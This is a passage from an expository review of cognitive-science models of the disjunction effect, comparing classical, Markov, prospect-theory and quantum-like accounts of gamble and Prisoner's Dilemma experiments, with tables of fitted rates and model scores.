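| Not known | ½√200 − ½ × 2√100 ≈ −2.9 | 0 | Refuse |

The student breaks the sure-thing principle, although she uses the correct odds of one half throughout. Broekaert and colleagues object that prospect theory can't account for their own results. It predicts that people will play more as the stakes rise, but their participants played less. It also can't explain why people who began with the unknown-result questions played more often when they didn't know the result. These are good reasons to doubt prospect theory as an account of the later data, but they don't count against classical probability.

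Gelastopoulos and Le Mens note that their argument doesn't cover experiments like Croson's, where the researchers ask some players to guess the opponent's move. These players receive no news, so the difference between learning a fact and the fact being true doesn't arise. The question is then whether classical probability allows people to choose differently just because someone asked them to guess.

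### Classical models that fit the same rates

Nasu and Maruyama interpret "the opponent defects" in the law as what the player expects, not what the opponent does. Averaging the two rates observed when the move is known then requires assuming that every player who doesn't know the move is still certain of it, with some sure that the opponent will defect and the rest sure that he will cooperate. They drop this assumption and let expectations range from 0 to 1.

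Three groups of players are enough to reproduce the 1992 results. Suppose that 10% feel sure the opponent will cooperate, and defect 84% of the time, like players who know that he cooperated. Another 10% feel sure he will defect, and defect 97% of the time. If the remaining 80% are unsure and defect 56% of the time, the total is

0.1 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.63,

which is the observed rate. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, including any that the quantum model can produce.

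That generality is also a weakness, because a model that can fit every possible result doesn't explain the one that occurred. No experiment in this literature measured the 56%, so we can choose whatever value produces the observed total. If 90% of choices had been defections, the model could fit that by having unsure players defect 90% of the time, and if only 20% had been, by having them defect 2% of the time.

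The table shows what share of people could play or defect without knowing the outcome, given the known rates in the 1992 experiments.

| Rule | Gamble: share who play | Prisoner's Dilemma: share who defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two known rates, with any weights | 59–69% | 84–97% |
| Interference formula with equal weights | 28% to almost 100% | 84–97% |
| Disjunction law | 28–100% | 81–100% |
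| Nasu and Maruyama's graded expectations | Anything between 0 and 100% | Anything between 0 and 100% |
| Observed | 36% | 63% |

The interference formula rules out more possible results than graded expectations do, which is a strength in a theory. But in the gamble it allows almost the same range of results as a population in which nobody violates the sure-thing principle, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the original result lies well outside the range it allows.

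Nasu and Maruyama describe two earlier classical attempts. In one, published in 2018, Moreira and Wichert added hidden variables to a network of ordinary probabilities and could match the Prisoner's Dilemma rates. But the networks became increasingly complicated, and no single simple one covered both the known and unknown conditions, so they preferred a quantum-like network.

In a 2022 paper, Xin and colleagues kept the Markov model's four combinations of belief and action but made the thinking process depend on how uncertain the player is. Their model is not covered by Pothos and Busemeyer's proof, which assumes the process is much the same whether or not the player knows the opponent's move. Pothos and Busemeyer did consider letting wishful thinking operate only when the move is unknown, but in their Markov model this changes beliefs without changing how often people defect.

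Such a model could work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Pothos and Busemeyer's Markov model, the chance of defecting starts at 50% and rises as the payoffs take effect. If uncertainty weakened that effect, players who didn't know the other player's move would stay closer to 50%, and their 63% defection rate is closer than the 84% and 97% seen when the move was known. But a weaker effect of the payoffs couldn't by itself explain the gamble, where both known rates are above 50% and the unknown rate is below it.

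Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, give the most general classical answer. They represent a decision as a process that turns a person's mental state into an answer and a new mental state. Many researchers have compared quantum models with classical ones in which answering a question leaves the mental state unchanged. Tull and Ozawa agree that those classical models fail, for example because people's answers can depend on the order of the questions. But they prove that if answering can change the mental state, a classical Markov model exists for essentially any data on sequential decisions. This covers experiments like Croson's, since making a guess may change how a player feels about the game.

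The same approach gives a simple model of the gamble. A student who doesn't know her result is in an unsettled state, in which she plays 36% of the time. News of a win moves her to a state in which she plays 69% of the time, and news of a loss to one in which she plays 59% of the time. This is a valid classical model, but it only restates the results.

Tull and Ozawa think that another kind of evidence could still rule out classical models. Physicists rule them out by showing violations of Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly the results of two separate measurements can be correlated if only a shared past connects them. Researchers would have to find pairs of decisions, made in parallel, whose correlations exceed such a limit. The disjunction experiments don't test this because they record one choice at a time.

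Quantum models may still be worth using because they can be simpler, with fewer adjustable parameters. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge this advantage for models that treat each answer as a standard quantum measurement, but they also point out that these models can't reproduce an important combination of findings, in which people's answers depend on the order of the questions but stay the same when a question is repeated.

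### How well the models fit the gamble

Broekaert and colleagues compared three models on their own data. The logistic model turns the appeal of a bet directly into a probability of playing. The Markov and quantum-like models describe changing beliefs and intentions, and the researchers made these two as similar as they could. Each of the three models had nine adjustable numbers to fit 30 rates, one for each combination of three versions of the question, five sizes of bet and two question orders.

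They ranked the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. A lower score is better. All three models had nine parameters, so the ranking depended only on *G*, which measures how far a model's rates are from the observed ones.

| Participants | Logistic | Markov | Quantum-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all ten single bets (393 people) | 62.15 | 70.96 | 18.96 |
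| More cautious (429 people) | 61.00 | 52.77 | 23.23 |
| Total | 123.15 | 123.73 | 42.19 |

The quantum-like model fit the data clearly better than the other models. If all the answers were independent, a correct model would score below about 33 for each group 95% of the time, and only the quantum-like model did.

The comparison favored the quantum-like model, even though the models had equal numbers of parameters. In the logistic model, the appeal of a bet with an unknown first result is always a weighted average of its appeal after a win and after a loss, so the rate of playing can't fall outside the range of the two known rates. Broekaert and colleagues expected the Markov model to fail for a similar reason. In the quantum-like model, one of the nine parameters is an angle that lets the unknown rate rise above or fall below both known rates. The result therefore shows that a model that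 can produce the observed pattern fits better than two that can't. A fairer comparison would include a classical model in which not knowing has its own appeal, with a penalty for any extra parameters. All the scores come from the data that Broekaert and colleagues used to fit the models, so they don't show which model would best predict new choices.

### Why would uncertainty favour doing nothing?

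Much of the data that the quantum-like model fitted so well showed a rise in playing among people who started with the unknown results, which is the opposite of reluctance. The same mathematics fits the fall in playing in 1992 and, on average, the extra cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Interference can go in either direction, depending on parameters that researchers choose to match the data.

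Nothing in these models distinguishes acting from doing nothing. Pothos and Busemeyer's model makes beliefs tend to match plans, but "play" and "don't play" are just labels for two possible plans. In Nasu and Maruyama's model, unsure players could lean either way. A Markov model of the gamble simply includes a state in which people who don't know their result play less often. Yukalov and Sornette do predict that uncertainty makes people less likely to act, but only because they assume it.

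Prospect theory at least gives a reason to refuse the second bet, because a student who leaves out the result of the first bet sees a possible loss of $100. But this is a reason to avoid a risky bet, not to avoid acting, so she would also cancel a second bet that went ahead by default.
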